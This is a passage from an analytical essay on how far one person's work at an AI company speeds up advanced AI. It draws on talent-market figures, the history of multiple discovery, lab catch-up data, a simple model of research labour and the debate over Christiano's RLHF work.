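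The shortage is most severe at the top. In Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. tportal's *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela* suggests that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world can build the most advanced systems. They know things like how large to make a model, how to mix its data and which experiments have already failed. Much of this can be learned only by running very large training jobs, and few organisations have enough chips to provide that experience. Higher pay can't quickly produce more such people, so *s* is low.

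Chinese AI companies pay a few people far more than the rest. According to Wallstreetcn, a few people on each company's model team can earn more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year. Each large company has another 10 to 20 people who earn more than 10 million yuan. Ordinary researchers, by far the largest group, earn 2 to 3 million. Even doctoral interns in the most important areas can now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of about 10,000 yuan a month two years ago.

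Employers also compete for less specialised staff, but with much smaller sums. Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) reports that Serval, an AI startup trying to fill 100 engineering posts, was offering $30,000 signing bonuses.

Much of this recruitment only moves people between companies. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main AI models, in a year, and that roughly 30 of them joined Tencent. Tencent filled those posts by creating vacancies at ByteDance. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Meta replaced almost all of them in number, but this doesn't show whether the field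 could replace 785 researchers who gave up AI.

Anthropic, by contrast, had 5,300 employees in September 2026, more than five times the 940 or so it had when 2024 ended, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. A company growing that fast might hire everyone it can find who meets a certain standard, which Kuhn calls threshold hiring. If it does, nobody replaces a person who turns down a job, and the company has one fewer employee.

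Paul Christiano was sceptical in a comment on Kuhn's post. He pointed out that something must determine the standard, and expected it to rise as people enter a field and fall as they leave. If one person turned down a job, someone who would otherwise have just missed out would then eventually get in. Todd thought that a fast-growing company might take several years to reach that point, which is about as long as people normally stay in a job.

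The effect of refusing a job also depends on what limits the company's growth. A refusal slows that growth if the company can't find enough good candidates, but if its managers can train only so many newcomers each month, a refusal frees a place for someone else.

### What very high pay shows

In July 2025, reports emerged that Meta had offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to 宁明亮Seerning, OpenAI head Sam Altman publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. Whatever the true amount, a large offer does not by itself show that nobody could replace the person who receives it.

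The pay doesn't prove this. Suppose a company is about to spend $1 billion on computing. The best researcher available would save it 10 per cent of that, and the next best 9 per cent. The company should be willing to pay up to $10 million more for the better one, even though the other would save nine-tenths as much. High pay is a sign that *c* × (1 − *r*) is large in money terms, which can happen even when *r* is close to one, if *c* is big enough.

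Companies also pay to keep people away from their rivals. 宁明亮Seerning argues that the highest salaries are a premium for whichever position is currently the tightest bottleneck, and that companies set them based on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. If so, a researcher's pay can be much higher than the acceleration they cause would justify. If a researcher's move from one laboratory to another slows the first by ten days and speeds up the second by ten days, both have a reason to bid, but the field as a whole may be no faster.

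Some of the most striking figures don't measure how hard an employee is to replace. In *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*, Wilkins cites a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, though a few enormous awards could have raised that average. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's employees and other holders had options worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, at an average exercise price of $2.89 a share. Much of that gain presumably comes from the rise in Anthropic's share price after it granted the options, so an employee who joined early could be very rich and fairly easy to replace.

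High pay and easy replacement can have the same cause. Todd's example is the British barrister, whose profession limits its numbers. This keeps salaries high and leaves many qualified people who would gladly take any place that opened. Pay can also understate how hard someone is to replace, since some surgeons seem to be much better than others on the same salary.

AI models may now do part of the work of a programmer who turns down a job. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, so colleagues could perhaps cover for a missing engineer by giving the models more work. But the average engineer there also contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If the company is short of people to direct and check that work, losing an engineer could slow it down more than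 before.

### Which jobs others would fill

Replacement is probably nearly complete for jobs that many people outside AI already do. An accountant or a recruiter at an AI company has skills that thousands of other employers use, so a small rise in pay would attract plenty of substitutes. If *s* is 9 and *d* is 1, one person's refusal reduces employment at AI companies by a tenth of a worker. The replacement most likely comes from an ordinary firm, where the vacancy does nothing to slow AI.

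Replacement may also be nearly complete for a junior engineer who barely got an offer, as long as the company has other applicants who are almost as good. One who ranked far ahead of the others is harder to replace. Applicants seldom learn how they ranked, so it is hard for them to rely on the claim that someone else would fill the job equally well, even when it is true.

Experienced researchers and engineers are somewhere in the middle. Other people can do their work, but they may take months to find and often come from a rival AI company, which then has to fill a vacancy. Todd's guess of a half seems as good as any for this group, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Someone in this group who expects to bring AI forward by ten days should assume that several of those days depend on their choice.

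The claim that someone else would fill the job is weakest for the few hundred people who can lead the largest training runs, at least until others gain the experience. When one of them moves to a competitor, the competitor's shortage of such people eases and the former employer's gets worse. If one leaves AI altogether, a new hire probably won't be able to do all of that person's work, though another laboratory may still make the same discoveries independently.

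## Whether the technology would arrive anyway

A researcher whom no employer could replace may still be dispensable if people elsewhere are about to make the same discoveries. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate every job in the economy, defend a strong version of this view. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now.

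Some people who argue that the technology would arrive anyway think of technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric lights before learning to generate electricity. Once the earlier inventions exist, they argue, the next one follows quickly. They compare humanity to a stream whose water still reaches the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

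The best evidence that a technology would arrive anyway is that inventors working independently often invent the same thing at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April.

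Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies, ideas and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and professional armies.

Barnett and colleagues think AI fits the pattern. They infer from the chip company Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They expect AI to replace nearly all human workers eventually, because a country that refused such an advantage would fall far behind the rest.

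### Sooner, later or in another form

When people say that a technology would arrive anyway, they may mean that it will arrive at some point, that it will arrive on the same date no matter who declines to work on it, or that it will take the same form. Accelerating a technology means making it arrive sooner, which is possible even if it is bound to arrive.

Most of this evidence supports only the claim that technologies arrive eventually. The Aztecs and the Spanish both came from regions with a long history of writing, but people in Mesopotamia were writing more than 2,000 years before anyone in Mesoamerica. Similarly, if the computing power for GPT-4 existed in 2020 and OpenAI trained the model in 2022, somebody could have trained it sooner, and without OpenAI it might have happened later. The simultaneous inventions are better evidence about timing, because the world would still have had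 Hall's aluminium process in 1886 without Hall.

Barnett and colleagues write that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use, but not to give it up, and that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. They favour hastening it, partly because it could lead to cures that extend billions of lives. The essay ends by recruiting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

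Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI models that each serve one person. In *Technocalvinism*, he argues that if you truly believe something is inevitable, you don't need to do anything to bring it about. He compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and to John Calvin, who preached to people whose fate he thought God had already decided.

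That goes too far, because a person can be sure that something will happen and still want it to happen sooner. But Mechanize is asking engineers to join because it thinks their work will affect the pace of AI, so the recruiting line is a problem for engineers who use the essay to show that their work won't.

### How often someone else makes the discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He had already proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple. *Classics in Historiography of Science*,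 a blog post on his work, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

Again, this doesn't show that the discoveries would have come at the same time. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes some of the laws of heredity, which Gregor Mendel presented in 1865 and three other scientists rediscovered in 1900. It also includes a principle of hydrostatics that they credit to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years apart. Mendel's case is good evidence that somebody else would have discovered those laws eventually, but it also shows that a second discovery can come 35 years after the first.

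A list of examples can't show how common independent discovery is, either. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure this. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63 per cent said that someone else had published their result first at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened to their current project. Clancy reasons that if people were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of it happening at some point during a project was about 2.5 per cent.

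Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where researchers usually deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publishing. Using these deposits, they could see when two teams were unknowingly working on the same protein, which happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins. The rate for American patents was far lower, at about 0.02 per cent of successful applications, even if every dispute over who invented something first is counted as a real case of simultaneous invention.

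Clancy uses these rates to estimate what happens when someone drops an idea. If *p* is the chance that somebody else publishes it in a given year, and that chance stays constant, the probability that nobody publishes it within 20 years is

(1 − *p*)²⁰.

With *p* at 2 to 3 per cent, an ordinary idea that one researcher abandons has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of staying undiscovered for two decades.

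Important ideas are different because more people look for them. Hill and Stein used information available before anyone started work on a protein to predict how often other researchers would cite a paper about it. The proteins with the highest predicted citations attracted far more teams, and the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

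Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and searched for evidence that others had tried to make the same thing. He found it in 105 cases (55 per cent), and in 72 (38 per cent) more than one inventor succeeded or came close. For example, seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel.

These figures could be too high or too low as a guide to what would have happened without the original inventor. Potter's larger figure includes plausible designs that nobody built, such as the transistor-like device in Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent. Bell Labs didn't apply for its own transistor patent until 1948. On the other hand, inventors usually stop working on a problem once they hear that somebody else has solved it, so other people would probably have made some of the inventions that have only one known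 inventor.

Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge would probably be discovered even without the people who first found them, but more peripheral ideas might not be. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

A discovery that is almost certain to be made eventually may still take many years. Suppose an important discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being made each year. There is an 88 per cent chance that somebody makes it within 20 years, but the average wait is 1/0.1, or ten years. A researcher who makes it today therefore brings it forward by a decade on average.

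### When a whole group of scientists is missing

Wars have occasionally cut scientists off from each other for long enough to see whether both sides would make the same discoveries. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. After the war began, the share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The researchers compared the titles of papers and found that the two sides' topics became less similar in each year of the war.

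The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians in Moscow, including Vladimir Arnold, who began an important new branch of geometry. The United States had no equivalent of the two men, and American mathematicians did far less work in those areas than the size of their profession would suggest. In 1990 Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, said he had recently asked a Soviet mathematician about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

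Losing an outstanding scientist, or a group around one, can leave a gap that a large and talented profession doesn't fill for decades. But the new contact with Soviet mathematicians doesn't seem to have changed American mathematics much overall, since the number of papers and the citations to them stayed about the same. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have crossed the Iron Curtain, or that both sides may have found them independently.

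Neither case closely resembles AI research today. A scientist in 1916 could wait more than a year for an enemy country's journals, while an AI researcher can try a rival's model the day it comes out.

### Leading the parade

In *Leading The Parade*, John Wentworth compares some famous scientists to the person who walks at the front of a marching band. He expects that if that person wandered into a side street, the band would be briefly confused and then carry on along the planned route. A scientist can likewise be the first to reach a discovery without influencing where the field goes.

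Wentworth thinks Newton made little difference by developing calculus, since the world would have had it from Leibniz anyway. He thinks Claude Shannon probably made more of a difference by founding information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about 20 years earlier, but as far as Wentworth knows, nobody else had made significant progress towards the core ideas since. No new tool, evidence or demand had appeared that would explain the timing of the breakthrough. He thinks someone else would probably have taken decades to work out the theory.

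Wentworth suspects that most major discoveries are more like calculus, though he knows of no systematic attempt to check. He also thinks the useful question is "how many years would the discovery have been delayed?" He writes that making a discovery ten years early could be close to the most that anyone has achieved, though it may not sound impressive.

A researcher who is only a month ahead of everybody else can still matter to someone worried about acceleration, because without them the field would get to the same place a month later. When two people make the same discovery independently at about the same time, that shows only that either one was dispensable. Wentworth thinks somebody else would have found calculus soon after if neither Newton nor Leibniz had, since it would be surprising if nobody else was close. That seems likely, but the fact that two people found it is weak evidence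 that a third was close.

### Cloning, nuclear power and the wheel

Barnett and colleagues discuss two technologies that people seem to have stopped. They admit that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but point out that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They argue that even fully developed cloning would take many decades to give anyone a meaningful advantage, so it is too early to say that humanity has rejected it.

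This defends the claim that cloning will arrive eventually, but it implies that people can delay a technology for a generation. Anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast would welcome a delay that long. But cloning is a poor guide to AI because, as Barnett and colleagues argue, a cloned child takes decades to grow up, while a company can start selling a better AI model at once.

They explain nuclear power by pointing out that it has good substitutes, since a country that builds few reactors can burn coal or gas instead. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else is remotely as powerful, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. A technology needs only one successful builder to exist, so the fact that most countries have never built nuclear weapons does little to weaken the argument.

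Drago objects that they first said technologies emerge almost spontaneously when the conditions are right, but now make exceptions for those that have substitutes or no quick advantage. He also thinks energy is an example of people choosing what to develop. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels, which is partly why it became a cheap alternative. Drago hopes that AI tools that help workers could similarly become an alternative to AI that replaces them.

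The disagreement is mostly about the form AI will take. Barnett and colleagues had already argued that a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago admits that he can't guarantee his alternative would be competitive.

His claim that their theory is hard to disprove is more convincing. If people go without a technology, the theory's defenders can say that the technology offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. To test the theory fairly, they would have to say in advance which technologies are irresistible and by when each should appear.

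Drago also lists inventions that arrived very late or went unused. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but he points out that people can push carts and the Incas had llamas. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. These cases undermine the idea that every society adopts the best technology as soon as it can, but they are weak evidence that AI could be delayed for centuries, because several rich companies are already trying to build it.

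Barnett and colleagues give their own historical examples of failed restrictions. Catholic monarchs tried to control the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, an effort that failed within five years. But Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how much the restrictions delayed the spread of these technologies, which someone interested in acceleration needs to know.

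Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts more of their theory than Drago does. Keller identifies as a technodeterminist, someone who thinks that technology largely shapes society, but still thinks it matters how an outcome comes about. Britain was always going to lose its empire, Keller argues, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Similarly, reaching advanced AI sooner gives society less time to adapt and prepare. Keller thinks speeding AI up might still be worth it, but that people who do so should defend that choice instead of pretending they aren't making one.

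### How quickly AI companies catch up

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to measure how long one AI company stays ahead of the others. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 kept the highest score for about a year, while the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

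Companies further behind take longer to match the leading models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of three months. Its estimate for the period from January 2026 was four months.

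These figures suggest that someone else would get there anyway, though not always soon. If the company with the best model had never built it, a rival would typically have passed the same level within about seven weeks. That is still seven weeks of acceleration, and GPT-4's lead was about a year. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power for GPT-4 existed around 2020, so a better model from a second company came roughly four years after GPT-4 first became possible.

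The gap between two companies also differs from the delay that would follow if the leader dropped out, because rivals learn from one another. A new model from one company shows the others what is possible, and they can study its answers, read what its makers publish and hire the people who built it.

Suppose that company A makes an advance every 20 weeks and company B copies each one seven weeks later. A reaches the tenth advance in week 200, and B reaches it in week 207. If B would need 25 weeks for each advance without A's example, it would reach the tenth in week 250, so A's work brought that advance forward by 50 weeks, about seven times the visible gap. If B instead works everything out for itself and merely started seven weeks later, A's work brought the advance forward by only seven weeks.

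The visible gap can also be larger than the delay A's absence would have caused. If A had never existed, its engineers, chips and investors might have gone to B, which could then have moved faster than it did. In the extreme case, the tenth advance would have arrived no later than it did with A.

The size of the gap also depends on how people measure it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two can differ a lot if either company speeds up or slows down. Someone deciding whether to help build a new model needs the second figure, which nobody knows at the time. A rival may also catch up in programming while still trailing in other areas, so a similar overall score doesn't prove it has matched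 every important advance.

Drago argues that a few decisions brought general AI decades closer. Google published its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when it could have kept the idea to itself. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. It later released ChatGPT even though most people there didn't expect it to succeed, and an investment boom followed. Drago also mentions that experts' forecasts of how long general AI will take have shrunk tenfold since 2020.

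The forecasts don't show that these decisions were responsible, since experts may have underestimated how easy the problem was. Still, Drago's examples are a useful check on Epoch AI's figures, which compare companies that already had the transformer and were competing for the same investment. The figures can't show how much longer the field would have taken if Google had kept its paper secret, or if nobody had released a chatbot that made investors eager to fund the next one.

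## How far one person's work moves the date

Most people who work on AI make smaller contributions than the transformer paper or ChatGPT, and nobody could pick those contributions out afterwards. To test whether one of these people speeds up AI by only a negligible amount, we need a model of how the pace of research depends on the number of people doing it.

### One researcher for one year

Suppose that the pace of AI progress is proportional to

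*L*ᵃ

where *L* is the number of researchers and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If it were 0, extra researchers would add nothing. With *a* at 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 23 per cent faster. There are two main reasons to expect *a* to be below 1. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and their experiments need chips, which don't multiply when a company hires more people.

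Now add one person to a field of *N* researchers for a year. The pace rises by a factor of (1 + 1/*N*)ᵃ, which is almost exactly 1 + *a*/*N* when *N* is large. In that year the field makes slightly more than a year's worth of progress, and everything afterwards happens slightly sooner. The acceleration is about

*a*/*N* years.

If *N* is 10,000 and *a* is 0.3, one researcher brings advanced AI forward by about 16 minutes. A researcher a hundred times as productive brings it forward by about 26 hours. Both figures are only illustrations, since they use round numbers for *N* and *a*.

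The 16 minutes is the marginal effect, meaning the change from adding one person while everyone else stays as they are. It is less than an equal share of the year's progress, which would be 53 minutes per person, because without this person the others would have had slightly more computing power and slightly less overlap in their work. The 16 minutes is a value for *c*, so it doesn't yet allow for replacement. If other people would do half of this person's work if they didn't, only eight minutes depend on this person's choice.

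### Better numbers for the formula

*N* is hard to estimate because it depends on who counts as a researcher. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026 and OpenAI had roughly 4,000 in 2025. Those totals include recruiters and accountants but leave out Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies. So 10,000 seems a fair guess for the number of people who work on the most capable models, though 3,000 or 30,000 wouldn't be absurd. If *N* is 10,000, one researcher's effect would be 53 minutes or five minutes.

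There is slightly more evidence for *a*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses how much faster AI company staff would have to work for the pace of AI progress to double. Its author guesses about five times faster, and understands that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight. Anthropic's estimate implies roughly 40, which the author thinks is far too high. If working *k* times faster doubles the pace, then *k*ᵃ = 2, so *a* is ln 2 / ln *k*. The three estimates give *a* values of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19, which mean that one researcher among 10,000 brings AI forward by 23, 18 or 10 minutes.

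But these estimates are for faster workers rather than more workers. Two people working at normal speed have to explain things to each other, unlike one person working at double speed, so the right *a* for an extra person is probably lower. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and the research organisation Forethought cites a meta-analysis of it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Forethought also assumes that software research gets harder as programs approach the limits of efficiency, which the simple formula ignores.

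Differences in productivity between researchers matter much more than the exact value of *a*. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 researchers are each a hundred times as productive as the rest. They then do slightly more than half of the work, and the field has as much labour as 19,900 ordinary researchers. In this case, an ordinary researcher brings AI forward by only eight minutes a year, and one of the 100 most productive by about 13 hours.

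A new recruit rarely knows which group they will end up in. If the recruit has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a star, the expected acceleration is 16 minutes again, and half of it comes from that chance. So the figure for an ordinary recruit understates the expected acceleration, even if the recruit will almost certainly turn out to be ordinary.

### An estimate in hours of life

One writer on an online forum tried to express a small acceleration of AI as a number of lives. The discussion was about an engineer who was building software to automate part of programming. She knew some people considered AI dangerous but doubted her project would do much harm.

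The writer assumed that the project would take 400 hours, or a fifth of a working year. The writer also assumed that such projects bring advanced AI forward and that this increases the danger. Starting from the likely effect of an average machine-learning project, the writer estimated that people now alive would lose about 17 years of life in total as a result of this one. That is about 149,000 hours, or about 370 hours of life lost for each hour of work.

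Divided among 8 billion people, that total is about a fifteenth of a second each. If advanced AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone when it arrived, a project would only have to bring it forward by two-thirds of a second to cause that expected loss. By the formula above, a researcher who works for a fifth of a year brings it forward by about three minutes. So a much smaller acceleration than the formula's estimate would be enough to produce the writer's frightening total. The size of the total doesn't settle the moral question of whether anyone should add up fractions of a second in this way.

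One commenter objected that an average project is a poor guide to this one. The commenter thought the main danger came from work that advances the most capable systems, most of which happens at a few big companies. Other projects might even slow AI down by distracting people from that work, though they might also draw more people into the field. The important question was whether researchers at the big companies would use the engineer's tool to work faster. The writer accepted this and added that if the engineer would otherwise have joined one of those companies, her side project might delay AI.

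Another commenter complained that the calculation counted only harms, and that anything looks bad if you ignore its benefits. The writer replied that the engineer presumably knew the benefits already.

The writer then found a more serious problem. If nobody can change the chance that AI turns out well, bringing AI forward might be good overall, because people would enjoy any benefits for longer. The estimate therefore depends on whether people would use extra time to make AI safer. It also depends heavily on the starting figure for an average project, which, given the objection about frontier work, could be too high or too low by a very large factor.

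### When AI does part of the research

The engineer's project would be harder to dismiss today, because AI companies now use AI to do much of their own programming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents, nearly six for every employee, were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

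A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article about the report, gives some of the evidence. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human editing. The company's index of its models' abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 per cent increase in pace was not statistically significant.

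The two companies' figures are easier to reconcile than they look. If AI did 26 per cent of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would take 74 per cent as long, so the researchers would in effect be 1.35 times as fast. With *a* at 0.3, overall progress would be only 9 per cent faster. DeepMind would be unlikely to detect a 9 per cent rise if it couldn't distinguish a 30 per cent rise from chance.

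The speed-up may have grown since then. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, credited self-improvement with driving the recent leap in its models' abilities. He said this at the end of November, after the company had released several more models. Kavukcuoglu has a commercial interest in saying so, but he also sees far more of the work than outsiders do.

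It isn't obvious whether all this makes each human researcher matter more or less. If AI does the same work as people, it makes the field larger. Suppose that 10,000 people work alongside AI systems that do as much work as another 90,000 people would. One more person then brings advanced AI forward by 1.6 minutes instead of 16.

But if AI systems need people to direct them, each new person also puts more AI to work. Suppose everyone directs enough AI to do the work of ten people. The field then has ten times as much labour, but one more person still increases it by one part in 10,000, so the effect is still 16 minutes. Each of those minutes also contains more progress, because the field is moving faster. And if companies need only 1,000 people to direct all the AI they can run, each of those people brings AI forward by about 2.6 hours a year.

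Limited computing power could have the opposite effect. AI agents run on chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments, so a field with plenty of agents may be short of chips rather than labour. If *a* falls to 0.1 as a result, one more person among 10,000 adds only five minutes.

How far one person's work moves the date probably depends on their job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into research and engineering, which includes writing code and running infrastructure. At DeepMind, people still play the main part in choosing what to work on, designing experiments and finding out why training has gone wrong. Someone who does those things well may matter more than before, while someone who mostly writes code may matter less.

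That could change too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

### Imitators, investors and hype

Even an accurate estimate of how much someone's own work speeds up AI would leave out what that work leads other people to do. Matuschak agreed that his reading interface would barely speed anything up. But he makes prototypes and relies on others to copy them and turn them into products. He didn't expect a startup that copied his design to share his scruples. Successful copies would also attract investors, and he calls venture capital "an almost pure force of acceleration".

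He thought he could reduce these effects but not remove them. He decided to avoid hype, make his work less flashy, and write about the concepts in a design rather than the AI inside it. He would discuss harms readily but say little about what the models could do. He would also avoid gushing about AI papers on social media and be wary of appearing as a featured guest at AI events. These limits made his work harder, because he uses public conversation to develop his ideas.

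Glover used the word "spirals" for effects that reinforce themselves, as when one person's act encourages others to do the same and theirs encourage still more. Suppose that each AI project inspires an average of *m* others of the same size that would not otherwise have existed, and that each of those inspires *m* more. If *m* is below 1, the total effect is

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

times the effect of the original project. With *m* at 0.5, 16 minutes becomes 32. With *m* at 0.9, it becomes 2.6 hours. If *m* is 1 or more, the spiral continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of money or chips.

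For most people *m* is probably close to zero. An imitator adds to it only if they would otherwise have done something that speeds AI up less. That was more likely in 2018 than it is now, when almost every programmer has heard about AI and tried it. Matuschak may be an exception, since younger designers look up to him and he has changed the direction of people's careers before. A well-known researcher who publicly refuses to work on AI could also lead others to refuse, and they could influence others in turn.

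The advisers whom 80,000 Hours consulted also paid a lot of attention to indirect effects. The one who thought junior employees do little harm made an exception for people who raise money for an AI company or create hype about its results. Another, who thinks nobody has a plan for surviving advanced AI, objected to publishing advances, releasing models and making AI companies look very profitable, and suggested working somewhere that keeps its research private and doesn't advance the state of the art. A third told students not to worry, because the vast majority of student projects don't matter very much.

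Two engineers could do equally good work and speed up AI by very different amounts. If one improves a company's private software and the other publishes an impressive demonstration, the second could have a much larger effect.

### The dispute over human feedback

The best-documented argument about one person's effect on AI progress concerns Paul Christiano. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he began a project on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI system's behavior and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. Christiano wanted to make AI safer, and he hoped that solving the basic problem would let researchers start on harder ones. His colleagues applied the method to language models, and he later led the team that made it nearly ready for use in products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

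In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained partly with RLHF. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) answered people who thought his work on RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

He argued both that RLHF had a small effect and that others would have developed it anyway. RLHF wasn't very important commercially, he wrote, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. As it became more important, it also became "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would develop it. He expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of AI progress in general, since there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up.

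In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He thought his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that this work might have made progress a few tenths of a per cent faster in that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Progress that is 0.3 per cent faster for four years brings AI forward by 4.4 days. The formula gives the same figure for four years' work by someone a hundred times as productive as an ordinary researcher in a field of 10,000. Christiano didn't need to be that exceptional to have this effect, because the field was much smaller then.

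He added that this was in some sense a big acceleration and shouldn't be dismissed as unimportant. But he didn't think bringing something like ChatGPT forward by a week did much harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risks of AI in 2018 that losing a week of their work was a small loss.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, replied that he was "very confused". He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he thought its effect was comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI research. He also rejected the idea that others would soon have done the same. The only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

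Christiano thought Habryka was crediting RLHF with effects that had other causes. ChatGPT was the first of these models that OpenAI had trained to talk directly to ordinary users, and it was easy to try. It amazed people because they hadn't noticed how much the models had improved since GPT-3. He thought they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also complained that if people counted every important event this way, including Google's decisions and the invention of the transformer, the effects would add up to far more than the total change in investment.

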